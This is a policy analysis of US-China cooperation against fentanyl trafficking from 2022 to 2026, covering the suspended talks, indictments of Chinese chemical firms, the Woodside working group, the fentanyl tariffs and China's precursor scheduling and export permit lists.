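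They reached no agreement. On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. Three days later China announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) cancels three sets of military talks and suspends cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. Police pursuing a trafficker therefore lost both the drug talks and the obvious alternatives, legal assistance and cooperation on transnational crime.

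Rahul Gupta, director of the White House drug policy office, called Pelosi's visit a "pretext to step back from cooperation". He had a point, since the talks had made no progress for months. Felbab-Brown goes further, saying that for the next year and a half China deliberately failed to adequately enforce its own rules against precursor exporters and the cartels' money launderers. Outsiders could see so little that it is hard to prove the neglect was deliberate, though the neglect itself is easier to believe.

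Zha was more hopeful, writing in 2024 that China had not let its anger over Taiwan stop cooperation on individual cases. But his example, the Xingtai verdict, came almost three years before Pelosi's visit, so it isn't evidence that cooperation continued afterward.

### Twenty-nine months

In March 2022 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control three more fentanyl precursors: 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, the chemical that China's class definition had left out. China announced its own controls on them about 29 months later, in August 2024, according to the White House (2024). China had taken only eleven months after the March 2017 vote on NPP and 4-ANPP, based on dates from the Congressional Research Service (2022).

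| UN vote | Precursors | China's controls | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2017 | NPP, 4-ANPP | In force February 2018 | 11 months |
| March 2022 | 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP, norfentanyl | Announced August 2024 | 29 months |

Other countries can also take years to write a UN decision into law, so the fairest comparison is with China's own earlier speed. Industry's needs do not explain the slowdown well. When the United States asked China in 2021 to control 4-AP and two other precursors, none had a known lawful use. Chinese officials replied that even a useless chemical was worth leaving uncontrolled in case researchers later found a use for it. The same argument would have applied to NPP and 4-ANPP, which China had already controlled.

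A political explanation fits the dates better, though not perfectly. Cooperation was formally suspended for about 15 of the 29 months, and China did not list the chemicals until nine months after cooperation resumed. Two cases are also too few to rule out slow bureaucracy or pandemic disruption. Qin told Americans in September 2022 that China had "faithfully honored" its obligations under the 1988 treaty. That was six months after the vote, and China had not yet listed any of the three chemicals.

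### The indictments of 2023

With the talks suspended, the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies and four Chinese citizens in April 2023 over alleged dealings with the Sinaloa cartel, one of Mexico's two main fentanyl producers. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, had called off a trip to Beijing in February after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. He went in June and proposed a new working group on fentanyl. Chinese officials told him that the United States must first take the police institute off its blacklist, according to *U.S. Seeks to Revive China's Help in Fighting Fentanyl Production*, the US National Criminal Justice Association's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

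On 23 June, days after Blinken's visit, American prosecutors unsealed charges against four Chinese chemical companies and eight of their executives and employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges Against China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies* describes these as the first prosecutions of Chinese chemical manufacturers for trafficking fentanyl precursors into the United States. Two of the accused were already in custody after Fiji expelled them on 8 June and DEA agents arrested them.

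They worked for Amarvel Biotech, a company in Wuhan. According to the indictment, it advertised one precursor as a "Mexico hot sale" and offered to disguise shipments as dog food, nuts or motor oil. In November 2022 a DEA informant told one of its saleswomen that he was making fentanyl, and she replied, "I know." The company then shipped more than 200 kilograms of precursors to the United States, and its staff agreed to supply tonnes more after hearing that American customers had died. These allegations come from an undercover operation in which the government's informants placed the orders.

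The prosecutors built the case on what the sellers knew. Under that approach, someone who sells a chemical expecting the buyer to make fentanyl cannot use as a defence that it is not on China's list of controlled chemicals. One early shipment to New York contained about a kilogram of 1-boc-4-AP. The UN commission had voted to control that chemical in March 2022, but China did not control it until more than a year after the shipment.

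China had already protested about the sanctions. Yu Haibin, who had said at Xingtai that drug crime should stay out of politics, was now deputy head of the narcotics commission. In June he accused Washington of using drugs as an excuse for "smearing and suppressing China", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says US fentanyl sanctions are ‘smears and suppression’*. China Daily's *Drug-control authorities slam US fentanyl claims* reported the commission's statement that the sanctioned companies exported common products. That reasonably describes a tablet press, which any medicine factory needs, but it describes 1-boc-4-AP poorly. At the end of the month the Chinese embassies in the United States and Mexico published rebuttals of the new charges and urged Washington not to obstruct cooperation further, according to Global Times (2023).

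On 3 October the United States unsealed eight more indictments, against eight Chinese companies and twelve people (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Eight Indictments Against China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies and Employees*). The same day, the Treasury froze any American assets of 28 people and companies, 25 of them in China (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Targets Large Chinese Network of Illicit Drug Producers*).

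In 2022, Felbab-Brown predicted that indictments and sanctions would only make China more defensive unless the wider relationship improved. By 2024, she called the 2023 indictments "innovative and powerful" and counted them among the pressures that had helped bring Beijing back to negotiations. Her two judgments are compatible, since the wider relationship was also improving by then, but she gave American pressure much more credit in the second.

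### Who broke the trust

Her main argument, which she has made since at least 2022, is that China cooperates on drugs with governments with which it has, or wants, good relations and withholds help from the rest. She says it controlled the fentanyl class in 2019 partly in the hope of getting something in return. It wanted lower tariffs from the Trump administration and, later, less strategic rivalry from Biden's, but got neither. An international diplomat told her that Chinese officials believed they had acted "out of the goodness of their heart" and "didn't get anything out of it". By the end of 2021, she says, they had lost interest in meaningful cooperation. In her podcast interview with Felbab-Brown and Dews, she described the suspension of 2022 as China's "standard script".

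Australia is her best evidence. Its police spent two decades building ties with their Chinese counterparts, and in 2015 the two forces set up a joint unit that seized large shipments of methamphetamine and made arrests in both countries. China had its own reason to help, since it wanted Australia to send back Chinese citizens accused of corruption. From late 2017 Australia accused China of interfering in its politics, barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network and called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. These disputes over security and politics ended cooperation against drugs, which by 2021 had "been almost totally wiped out", in one diplomat's words.

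Beijing says China had no fentanyl epidemic and controlled the whole class of fentanyl-related substances out of goodwill. In its account, the United States then sanctioned the police scientists who did the work, over an unrelated dispute, and later punished Chinese companies for selling lawful goods. Qin asked Washington to improve relations and lift the sanctions on Chinese institutions so that cooperation could proceed.

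Despite their difference in tone, Felbab-Brown and Qin both say China's help on drugs depends on how the United States behaves in other matters. They disagree mainly about whether that is reasonable. Where they conflict on the facts, the evidence favors Felbab-Brown's account. China had stopped acting on American indictments before the blacklisting, and when it announced in August 2022 that it was suspending cooperation, it gave Taiwan, not the institute, as the reason.

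Still, calling the institute a "pretext" understates its importance. Beijing raised it in March 2022, September 2022 and June 2023. When Washington took it off the list in November 2023, a State Department spokesman, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*, conceded that the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation". Some China specialists had told Semafor that spring that Beijing would not cooperate without a major American concession on something like Taiwan or advanced technology, but it settled for much less.

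## The Woodside agreement and its working group, 2023 to January 2025

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California. They agreed to resume the anti-drug cooperation that China had suspended in August 2022, and to set up a working group to run it. They also agreed to start talks on artificial intelligence.

The bargaining over fentanyl had begun earlier. When a delegation of US senators raised the subject in Beijing that October, Chinese officials expressed sympathy for the victims. But China refused to discuss cooperation until Washington lifted its sanctions on the police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. and China commit to tackling fentanyl trafficking* (Moritsugu, 2024). The Biden administration quietly agreed to lift them.

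### What the two governments put in writing

Each government announced the agreement separately. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish working group on counternarcotics cooperation* (2023) is two sentences long and gives no terms beyond the group itself. The White House published a much longer fact sheet, which credits China with three other steps:

- It was sending its chemical industry a notice about enforcement of the rules on precursors and pill presses, the machines that turn powder into tablets.
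- It had begun to act against suppliers of synthetic drugs and precursors. Some companies had closed, and some had lost access to international payment accounts.
- It had resumed reporting suspicious shipments and suspected trafficking to an International Narcotics Control Board database, after a gap of nearly three years.

Neither announcement sets a deadline, a target for arrests or a way to check whether China was keeping its promises. Both also omit the forensic institute, so readers would not learn from them that the United States had given anything in return.

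The institute came off the trade blacklist the next day, 16 November. The legal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), refers only to "a removal proposal and review". It does not mention fentanyl, Xinjiang or any condition China had to meet. Its docket number begins with 231114, apparently for 14 November 2023, which suggests officials had the rule ready before the presidents met. The State Department openly tied the removal to drugs, as Ching reported in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (2023).

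According to the notice, a committee drawn from several departments must vote unanimously to remove a name from the blacklist but needs only a majority to add one. In principle, the US government could therefore have put the institute back on the list more easily than it took it off.

*Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (Yang, 2023) reports that China's narcotics commission counted the National Narcotics Laboratory as a second body removed from the list. *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023) describes the institute's entry as "including the National Narcotics Laboratory address". If so, the sanctions did cover the laboratory, as Chinese officials had complained.

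It is unclear which government moved first, because the sources disagree on when China took its first steps. The fact sheet dates China's renewed reporting to the beginning of November, two weeks before the summit. At a White House briefing in January 2024, officials said that both the reports and the notice to industry came after the presidents met. Felbab-Brown's *US-China relations and fentanyl and precursor cooperation in 2024* (Brookings, 2024) puts the notice before the summit. On the reporting, the fact sheet is probably more reliable than officials' memories two months later. In any case, the first Chinese steps and the American concession came within weeks of each other, so neither government had to trust the other for long. China did not have to act on its harder promises, on arrests and new controls, until after the institute was off the list.

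### How the working group operated

The Counternarcotics Working Group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Jennifer Daskal, a deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, led an American delegation that included Anne Milgram, the head of the DEA, and senior officials from the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, opened the talks and said the two sides had agreed on a work plan. Officials met in smaller groups the next day.

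The working group was meant to bring together the people who could make arrests and schedule chemicals, as it had no power to do either itself. The White House listed its tasks as coordinating police action, tackling the misuse of precursors and pill presses, pursuing traffickers' money and sharing information about new drugs. The United States also wanted newly identified chemicals to be controlled.

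Officials at the January briefing said China was acting partly on American tips and partly on its own information, and they hoped for more of both. They thought Chinese police could find many offenders without help, for example by looking for companies that advertised many chemicals with little commercial value or shipped in bulk under pre-printed labels. They also wanted sellers to check who their customers were.

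After long resistance, China agreed in Beijing to control exports of pill presses, which traffickers use to make counterfeit medicines, and to cooperate against money laundering. Representatives of Chinese banks attended some of the side meetings, according to Felbab-Brown's testimony, published by Brookings.

Rahul Gupta, the White House drug policy director, visited Beijing on 19 and 20 June. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other about new synthetic drugs and to continue exchanges between their scientists, according to the White House (2024). Gupta also met representatives of the shipping industry and toured a centre that screens packages.

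The group's senior officials met again in Washington on 31 July. Wei Xiaojun, head of the police ministry's narcotics bureau, led a Chinese team that included the Ministry of Commerce and the customs service, according to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting* (2024). Those two agencies mattered because police can investigate a seller, but the commerce ministry issues export permits and customs officers clear cargo. According to Wang's *China, US deepen drug fight* (2024), both sides reviewed cases, scientific exchanges and the removal of online advertisements.

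Most of the contact took place between these meetings. According to the State Council Information Office, China's narcotics bureau was in touch with American agencies daily by hotline, and the two sides exchanged information more than 100 times from the start of 2024. That count doesn't show how many exchanges were useful. Meanwhile, the United States was reducing its presence in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, Milgram reportedly attributed the DEA's office closures there to the agency's "limited and strained resources".

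### The record for 2024

The table separates new rules from warnings, policing and arrests.

| Date | What China did | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Warned chemical companies about precursors and pill presses | Warning |
| November 2023 | Reported 145 incidents to the international database | Information sharing |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | Acted against some suppliers, which closed or lost payment accounts | Enforcement |
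| May 2024 | Detained a money-laundering suspect wanted in the United States | Arrest |
| June 2024 | Announced controls on 46 more drugs | Rule |
| By June 2024 | Blocked or removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements | Enforcement |
| 1 September 2024 | Began controlling three fentanyl precursors and four other chemicals | Rule |

Neither government reports a conviction for selling fentanyl precursors in its account of the year. The State Council Information Office reports sentences in two joint drug cases but does not date them. It reports only "breakthrough progress" in three joint investigations since 2024, including the money-laundering case.

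American officials said China's action against suppliers around the time of the summit was its first against sellers of chemicals for synthetic drugs since 2017. They did not say how many companies had closed or whether anyone had gone to prison.

They had high hopes for the notice to industry, because a similar one in 2019 had preceded a steep fall in seizures of fentanyl from China. The comparison was optimistic, because in 2019 China was also outlawing the whole fentanyl class, whereas in November 2023 it still controlled only two fentanyl precursors, NPP and 4-ANPP. Many of the companies that received the new notice could ignore it without breaking Chinese drug law. Beijing was using American law to deter sales that its own law allowed. It warned companies in the notices that they might face American sanctions and prosecution, according to Felbab-Brown (2025), in *The Fentanyl Crisis*.

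The advertising figure is also hard to interpret. It includes advertisements for finished drugs as well as precursors, and the Chinese government gives no starting date, so some of the removals may have come before Woodside. The government also says it ordered 14 online platforms to correct their practices or shut down. Removing an advertisement makes a seller harder to find but does not close the business. Felbab-Brown found that companies under American sanctions came back online with slightly altered names.

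### An arrest on American information

The clearest result of police cooperation came on 18 June 2024. American prosecutors unsealed charges against 24 people accused of laundering money for the Sinaloa cartel, and China said it had one of them in custody and was pursuing its own charges, according to the White House's *Statement from Homeland Security Advisor Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall on New Actions* (2024). Mexico had detained another.

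The cartel had dollars from drug sales in American cities and needed to move their value to Mexico. According to the DEA (2024), a Chinese network took the cash and resold it to wealthy Chinese customers, who spent it on homes, vehicles and luxury goods in the United States. In such schemes, launderers make matching deposits in different countries, so the cash does not have to cross a border. The customers get dollars abroad, which are hard to obtain legally under China's currency controls.

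Xinhua's *Chinese police probe into money laundering case in anti-drug cooperation with US* (2024) identifies the detained man only as Tong. He had started a car dealership in the United States in 2017 and exchanged yuan for dollars on the side. Chinese police acted on an American lead, but they were investigating illegal currency trading.

The charge shows that Beijing had its own reason to pursue Tong, whose business helped people move money out of China. A broker who sells an unlisted precursor to Mexico does China no comparable harm. The case also shows that Chinese police can find a suitable domestic charge when they want to help. Felbab-Brown reports that American officials praised the police's "creativity" in fitting cases to Chinese law.

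The two countries continued to cooperate on illicit finance after the arrest. The US Treasury and China's central bank set up a formal channel for exchanges, which Felbab-Brown calls a "big breakthrough" because China had refused such help for years. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Mexico- and China-Based Money Launderers Linked to the Sinaloa Cartel* (2024) says the department was extending this work with China even as it announced new sanctions on launderers based there.

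Police made no similar breakthrough against precursor sellers. Early in 2024, Chinese officials had warned that they could not make many arrests because their laws had no equivalent of the American charges of conspiracy, racketeering or material support for a criminal group, which prosecutors can use even when the chemical is legal. Felbab-Brown replied that a state with extensive policing powers and severe drug laws should either change the law or use other charges, such as fraud. The Tong case only partly supports her, because unlicensed currency dealing is already a crime in China, while selling an unlisted chemical usually is not.

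### The new controls

The 46 substances that China announced during Gupta's visit were finished drugs, several of them synthetic opioids. Felbab-Brown said on a podcast with Dews that China had also controlled nitazenes, another family of potent opioids, as a class that summer. The Congressional Research Service dates the class-wide control to after June 2025.

Next, on 2 August, the police ministry and five other agencies announced controls on seven chemicals, according to Exovera's *China Imposes Controls on Three Fentanyl Precursors*. The seven included 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, three fentanyl precursors whose controls had been long delayed. China Daily later described all seven as chemicals used to make fentanyl, but the White House counted only three as fentanyl precursors.

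Since 1 September 2024, makers and sellers of the three precursors have had to report their quantities to local authorities, and buyers have needed approval from county police. These rules are lighter than those for NPP and 4-ANPP, which require provincial approval. The export rules are strict for all five chemicals. The commerce ministry can issue a permit only after the police ministry has asked the importing country, through an international online system, to confirm that the purchase is lawful.

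By March 2025 no Chinese company had applied to export any of the five precursors, according to the State Council Information Office. That suggests there was little or no lawful export trade to protect. It also means any shipments from China were illegal, so police had a simpler case to bring against any they found.

Traffickers had already moved on from the three chemicals. In 2024 the UN listed two more, which China did not control until mid-2025. China made even less progress on pill presses. Felbab-Brown's review of its measures in 2024 includes no new rule on them, despite the promise made in Beijing that January.

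### Was it a good bargain?

Several House Republicans objected to the trade as soon as they learned of it, according to Inside Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China's help on fentanyl*. A letter from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, accused the administration of "giving the CCP a victory on the world stage". Their complaint had some merit, because Washington had blacklisted the institute over the repression of Uyghurs and delisted it without claiming that anything in Xinjiang had changed.

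The removal was a side payment, a benefit given to a government for acting on a problem that mostly harms someone else. Neither government would have put it that way. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, spoke of "the removal of the obstacle of unilateral sanctions", as though the United States had corrected a mistake. A State Department spokesman called it "an appropriate step to take" given what China was willing to do.

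The United States gave up little. It kept its tariffs and technology restrictions, and it continued to sanction Chinese traffickers. In return, by September 2024 China had detained a wanted man and scheduled three chemicals that it had left uncontrolled for more than two years. The Strategist's *No, China isn't really suppressing its production of fentanyl precursors* (2024) points out that the 1988 UN treaty already obliged China to control those chemicals, and that they were a tiny share of the hundreds of precursors it had exported over two decades.

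John Coyne, a drug-market specialist at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, called the new rules "little more than a public-relations stunt", as Mann reported in *Critics wary as China promises tighter fentanyl controls* (2024). Republican staff who had investigated China's export subsidies for a House committee told Mann that the subsidies were still in place. They also said they had found no new evidence of planned prosecutions. Ray Donovan, who retired as the DEA's chief of operations in 2023, told ProPublica that China had been claiming to crack down for years. His scepticism is understandable, but most of his experience predates the working group.

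American officials made modest claims for the new rules. One told Mann that the rules "give us a hook to push them to do more", and that China could do a lot more. Scheduling does give the United States that leverage, because once a chemical is on China's own list, Chinese police can no longer say that the law prevents them from acting. After Biden left office, the State Department still described China's enforcement as "uneven and opaque".

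Felbab-Brown's assessment is the most useful because she set out her tests in advance. In April 2024 she said she would watch whether China acted on American intelligence, shared its own, prosecuted offenders, supervised its chemical industry consistently and made companies check their customers. By October she reported that the two countries were sharing intelligence with each other and that China had warned its industry. But she saw no "robust prosecution", and China had not adopted customer checks, which its officials considered too costly. She rated the cooperation between 4 and 5 out of 10 and called China's steps so far "low hanging fruit". Her 2025 review is slightly more positive, mainly because of the progress on money laundering and because American officials told her they believed fewer precursors were leaving China in the second half of 2024.

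Chinese officials talked less about results than about how the United States should behave. At the launch, Wang Xiaohong said the work would rest on "mutual respect, managing differences, and mutually beneficial cooperation", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *China and US start working group to combat flood of fentanyl*. Ip and Dang reported that after Tong's arrest, a Chinese narcotics officer said cooperation could not rest on "fiction, exaggeration and overinterpretation". In August, Global Times warned that Washington will undo what the two sides have achieved if it politicises fentanyl and "smears other countries again".

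The United States soon fell short of that standard. In September 2024 it again put China on the Majors List, its annual list of major drug-producing and transit countries, where China had first appeared a year earlier. Chinese officials had expected their renewed help to get China off it. Felbab-Brown had predicted early in the year that they might be disappointed. Their hopes were probably unrealistic, because Congress had widened the list's definition in 2022 to cover sources of precursors, and China was still the largest. Republican politicians also continued to blame China for American deaths. Chinese officials said that the cooperation would not survive extensive new tariffs.

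## Tariffs, export permits and summits, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and within two weeks imposed a 10 percent tariff on nearly all Chinese goods over fentanyl. It took effect on 4 February. He doubled it on 4 March, saying that Beijing had not done enough to stop the fentanyl trade. He imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency. No earlier president had used it to impose tariffs.

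The tariff put pressure on the Chinese government but had little effect on the people who sold precursors. China earns very little from precursors, while the United States bought roughly $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. A toy factory in Guangdong could lose orders because of the tariff, but a broker in Wuhan who shipped chemicals to Mexico paid no tariff. Trump's orders also did not specify a list of chemicals or a number of arrests that would end the tariff, so Beijing could not know how much action would be enough.

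China retaliated with tariffs on American coal, gas and farm machinery in February and on farm produce in March. It published its white paper on fentanyl on 4 March, the day the American tariff doubled, and used a long account of its rules, laboratories and joint investigations to counter the charge behind the tariff. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then accused the United States of answering goodwill with tariffs, according to *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

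Wang had some grounds for complaint, because Chinese exporters faced a new 20 percent duty a year after China resumed cooperation. But "goodwill" was an overstatement, because Washington had already lifted the sanctions on the forensic institute in exchange for that cooperation.

### Cooperation under the tariff

Some cooperation continued despite the tariffs, although Chinese officials had warned beforehand that it would not. In February 2025, the month of the first tariff, the DEA gave China information about a ship carrying drugs in the South China Sea. Chinese narcotics police and the coast guard intercepted it south-west of Huangyan Island (Scarborough Shoal), arrested seven people and seized nearly 5 tonnes of methamphetamine. Thai police also took part, according to China Daily's *FBI, Chinese police bust synthetic drug traffickers* (2026). However, Beijing worries more about methamphetamine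 than any other drug, so the seizure is little evidence of its willingness to help with fentanyl.

The measures of mid-2025 are better evidence. China controlled the last two fentanyl precursors on the UN list a little over a year after the UN vote, much faster than it had controlled the previous three. It also controlled nitazenes as a class, before traffickers who found fentanyl harder to make could switch to them freely.

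Both measures came after the worst months of the trade war. In April the two governments had raised their tariffs on each other above 100 percent, and in May they agreed to a truce that suspended most of the increases. The fentanyl tariff was still at its peak of 20 percent when China took these steps, and the United States did not cut it in return that summer.

### The deal in South Korea

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump agreed to halve the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent, and Xi agreed to do more about precursor chemicals. China also dropped the tariffs it had imposed in March on American farm produce. Both tariff cuts took effect on 10 November.

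Under the 2025 bargain, the United States kept half the penalty, so it still had something to offer China for further action. At Woodside in 2023, it had removed a sanction in full and then had to hope that China would keep its promises.

The White House said that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others to the whole world. The measure China announced in November was more modest, requiring exporters to get a permit before sending any of 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Officials could effectively ban these exports by refusing every application, but the rule does not require them to.

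On 15 December, six weeks after the meeting, Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl and its core precursors as weapons of mass destruction. He said the measure would protect Americans from the drug's effects, according to *Трамп заявил, что обсудил с Си Цзиньпином экономические отношения* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The order directed the attorney general to seek heavier sentences for traffickers, and the State and Treasury departments to pursue their assets and the financial institutions that served them. It also directed officials to consider whether the military should lend resources to the Justice Department.

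Existing drug and sanctions law already allowed much of this. The words "core precursors" mattered most to China, because they put the chemicals its companies sold in the same category as the finished drug. A Chinese bank that handled payments for a precursor seller also had a new reason to worry. The order did not undo the Busan agreement, and China did not withdraw its permit rule in response.

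### How the export permit list works

The permit list extends a system that China already used closer to home. Exporters need permission to send certain chemicals to countries in China's catalogue of "specific countries". The catalogue includes Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, with a list of 41 chemicals, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). In November 2025 China added the United States, Mexico and Canada, with a separate, shorter list.

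Scheduling restricts a chemical from production onwards, whereas the permit list does not restrict production or sale within China. A company needs no permit under these rules to make a listed chemical, sell it to a Chinese factory or ship it to Germany.

This partly answers the objection Qin Gang made with his comparison to steel. China can watch the small share of an industrial chemical that goes to North America without burdening every lawful user. It also doesn't have to wait for a UN vote, and the September 2026 additions took effect the day the commerce ministry and four other agencies announced them.

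The list also weakens the old defence that Chinese police cannot act against exports of unscheduled precursors. A company that sends a listed chemical to Mexico without permission now breaks a Chinese rule.

Because the permits apply to only three destinations, traffickers can avoid them by having a broker sell a listed chemical to a buyer in a fourth country, who sends it on to Mexico. They can also still mislabel shipments or substitute unlisted chemicals.

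In September 2026 China closed one small gap by extending the list to any salts the chemicals can form. Chemists can turn many precursors into salts by combining them with an acid. The salt has a different name and may have a different customs code, but a drug maker can easily convert it back into the precursor.

For substances outside both systems, China issues warnings. On the same day as the September additions, the narcotics commission's office warned companies about medetomidine, a sedative that dealers add to illicit drugs, and tartaric acid, which drug makers can use to produce fentanyl-class substances. China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026) reports that the notice gave the customs codes for both and urged traders to obey Chinese and foreign law. The authorities may have stopped at a warning for tartaric acid because food companies and winemakers use it routinely.

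| Measure | Fentanyl-related chemicals covered | Effect inside China | Effect on exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling as a precursor | The seven on the UN list | Restricts production, sale and purchase | Permit needed for every country |
| Export permit list | 18 and their possible salts, by September 2026 | None | Permit needed for the United States, Mexico and Canada |
| Warning notice | Chemicals not yet controlled, such as tartaric acid | Advice to companies | Advice to companies |

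China sent earlier warnings to industry in November 2025 and May 2026, the months in which it created and then extended the North American list. Wei Xiaojun of the narcotics commission said at a June 2026 briefing that customs and postal authorities had also tightened inspections, according to China Daily's *China, US keeping drug control on a steady track* (2026).

How strictly China applies the permits is harder to judge. Xinhua's reports on the list omit how many companies have applied, how many the ministry has refused and how many shipments customs officers have stopped. The list for Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan is longer, probably partly because methamphetamine and heroin require different chemicals from fentanyl. Beijing may also take more care when the finished drugs could come back to China.

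### The tariff ends and the list grows

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff. It ruled that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, which also ended the broader "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump had based on the same law. The court did not consider whether China had earned any relief.

The ruling removed China's most direct reason to make concessions on fentanyl and had nothing to do with China's own conduct, so it created something close to a natural experiment. If China had acted only to get rid of the tariff, it could have stopped adding chemicals after February. Instead it added three in May and two in September.

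| Date | Event | US fentanyl tariff | Chemicals on the North American permit list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | 20% | None |
| November 2025 | The Busan agreement takes effect | 10% | 13 |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariff | None | 13 |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | None | 16 |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | None | 18 |

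As Fortune points out, China announced controls on the first two sets of chemicals after meetings between the leaders. It announced controls on the third set days before Xi's visit to the White House. New precursors do not appear on a diplomatic schedule. Chinese officials may have known for months that traffickers were using these chemicals and waited for a useful moment to announce the controls, or a summit may simply give several ministries a deadline. In either case, relations with Washington influenced the timing.

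Defenders of the tariff can point out that China controlled 13 chemicals when it was getting a tariff cut in return, but only five in the next ten months. The decline could also have happened without any loss of effort, because regulators usually deal with the most obvious chemicals first. Three rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

China still faced American economic pressure after the ruling. The judgment left in place the tariffs from Trump's first trade war, which rest mainly on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows duties in response to unfair trade practices, and the administration repeatedly said it would use it to replace the tariffs it had lost. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that China's tariff commission acknowledged those statements in November and said it would adjust its countermeasures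 according to what Washington did next.

The wider trade truce also gave both sides something to lose. At the Washington summit they agreed to extend it by only two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China kept a 10 percent tariff on American goods but continued to suspend another 24 percent, along with port fees and some restrictions on exports of critical minerals. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States extended its own suspensions, including those of measures against China's maritime industry. A Chinese refusal to act on fentanyl would therefore have put the truce at risk, even though the court had already removed the 10 percent US duty.

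Negotiations also offered possible gains. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and also agreed on an American coal deal and plans for communication about AI. By November they had not settled the tariff cuts.

In August 2026, members of Congress from both parties added a threat aimed specifically at the drug trade by reintroducing the CCP Fentanyl Sanctions Act. The House bill would target Chinese chemical manufacturers and online vendors. It would also allow sanctions on Chinese ships and ports that knowingly or recklessly help transport illicit synthetic drugs, according to News On AIR's *US lawmakers tighten China-linked fentanyl networks by reintroducing bill* (2026). Sanctions on a large port would hurt China far more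 than sanctions on a small broker, but an American president might hesitate to impose them for the same reason.

The court ruled that the president could not use IEEPA to tax Chinese goods, but he could still use it to impose some sanctions on Chinese companies without a new law. *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year*, in EconoTimes, reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House extended for another year the national emergency over drug trafficking that Biden declared in December 2021. That emergency also rests on IEEPA and lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign traffickers.

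The events of 2026 therefore count against the simple argument for tariffs, that China acts on fentanyl only while it faces a penalty over it. They do not show that China would have acted without any pressure. They also provide little evidence about whether the original tariff helped produce the first list, because that list came with a tariff cut.

### The joint investigations

Police cooperation picked up during the same period. In February 2026 the two countries held the 11th meeting of an intelligence exchange set up in 2002. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), officials discussed drug trends, joint investigations and precursor controls. The tenth meeting was in Shanghai in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the exchange had continued through the tariff war.

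The largest joint case that year began in early May, when the Americans sent China information about two Chinese nationals, surnamed Xing and Song. Chinese police linked them to an existing investigation and merged the cases. In mid-August they arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere, including Xing and Song. The FBI was the American partner. US authorities had already arrested two Americans who allegedly bought chemicals from China, made synthetic cannabinoids with them and supplied the drugs to inmates in several federal and state prisons.

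Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient in cannabis, are unrelated to fentanyl, but the case is relevant to the fentanyl trade because the precursors that police seized were not scheduled in China. The arrests suggest that the legal obstacle to pursuing sellers of unscheduled precursors is less absolute than Beijing has claimed. They do not prove that selling any unscheduled precursor is now punishable, because Xinhua does not name the charges and police may have had evidence of other crimes.

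Another result came in August, when a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursor chemicals abroad in a case based on information the DEA had provided in 2023. The verdict partly meets two of Felbab-Brown's tests, on prosecutions and on the use of American intelligence. However, Xinhua does not identify the chemicals or give the men's sentences, and the verdict came more than two and a half years after the tip, compared with a little over two years in the Xingtai case.

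China Daily describes two other cases from the year:

- In February police in Tianjin arrested a suspect surnamed Gong on American information, in an investigation of new psychoactive substances that dated from 2024. American authorities had already detained a suspect in Georgia.
- In April the two countries arrested two Chinese and three American suspects in Liaoning, Guangdong, Florida and Nevada. They seized drugs that included protonitazene, one of the nitazenes, and bromazolam, a sedative.

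These cases show that the two police forces can exchange information and make arrests on both sides of the Pacific. They offer much less evidence about fentanyl, because three of the four concern other drugs and the reports do not specify the chemicals in the fourth. Nearly all the details come from China's police ministry through state media. The ministry had reason to publicise successes, and it announced the Hebei arrests on 10 September, two weeks before the Washington summit.

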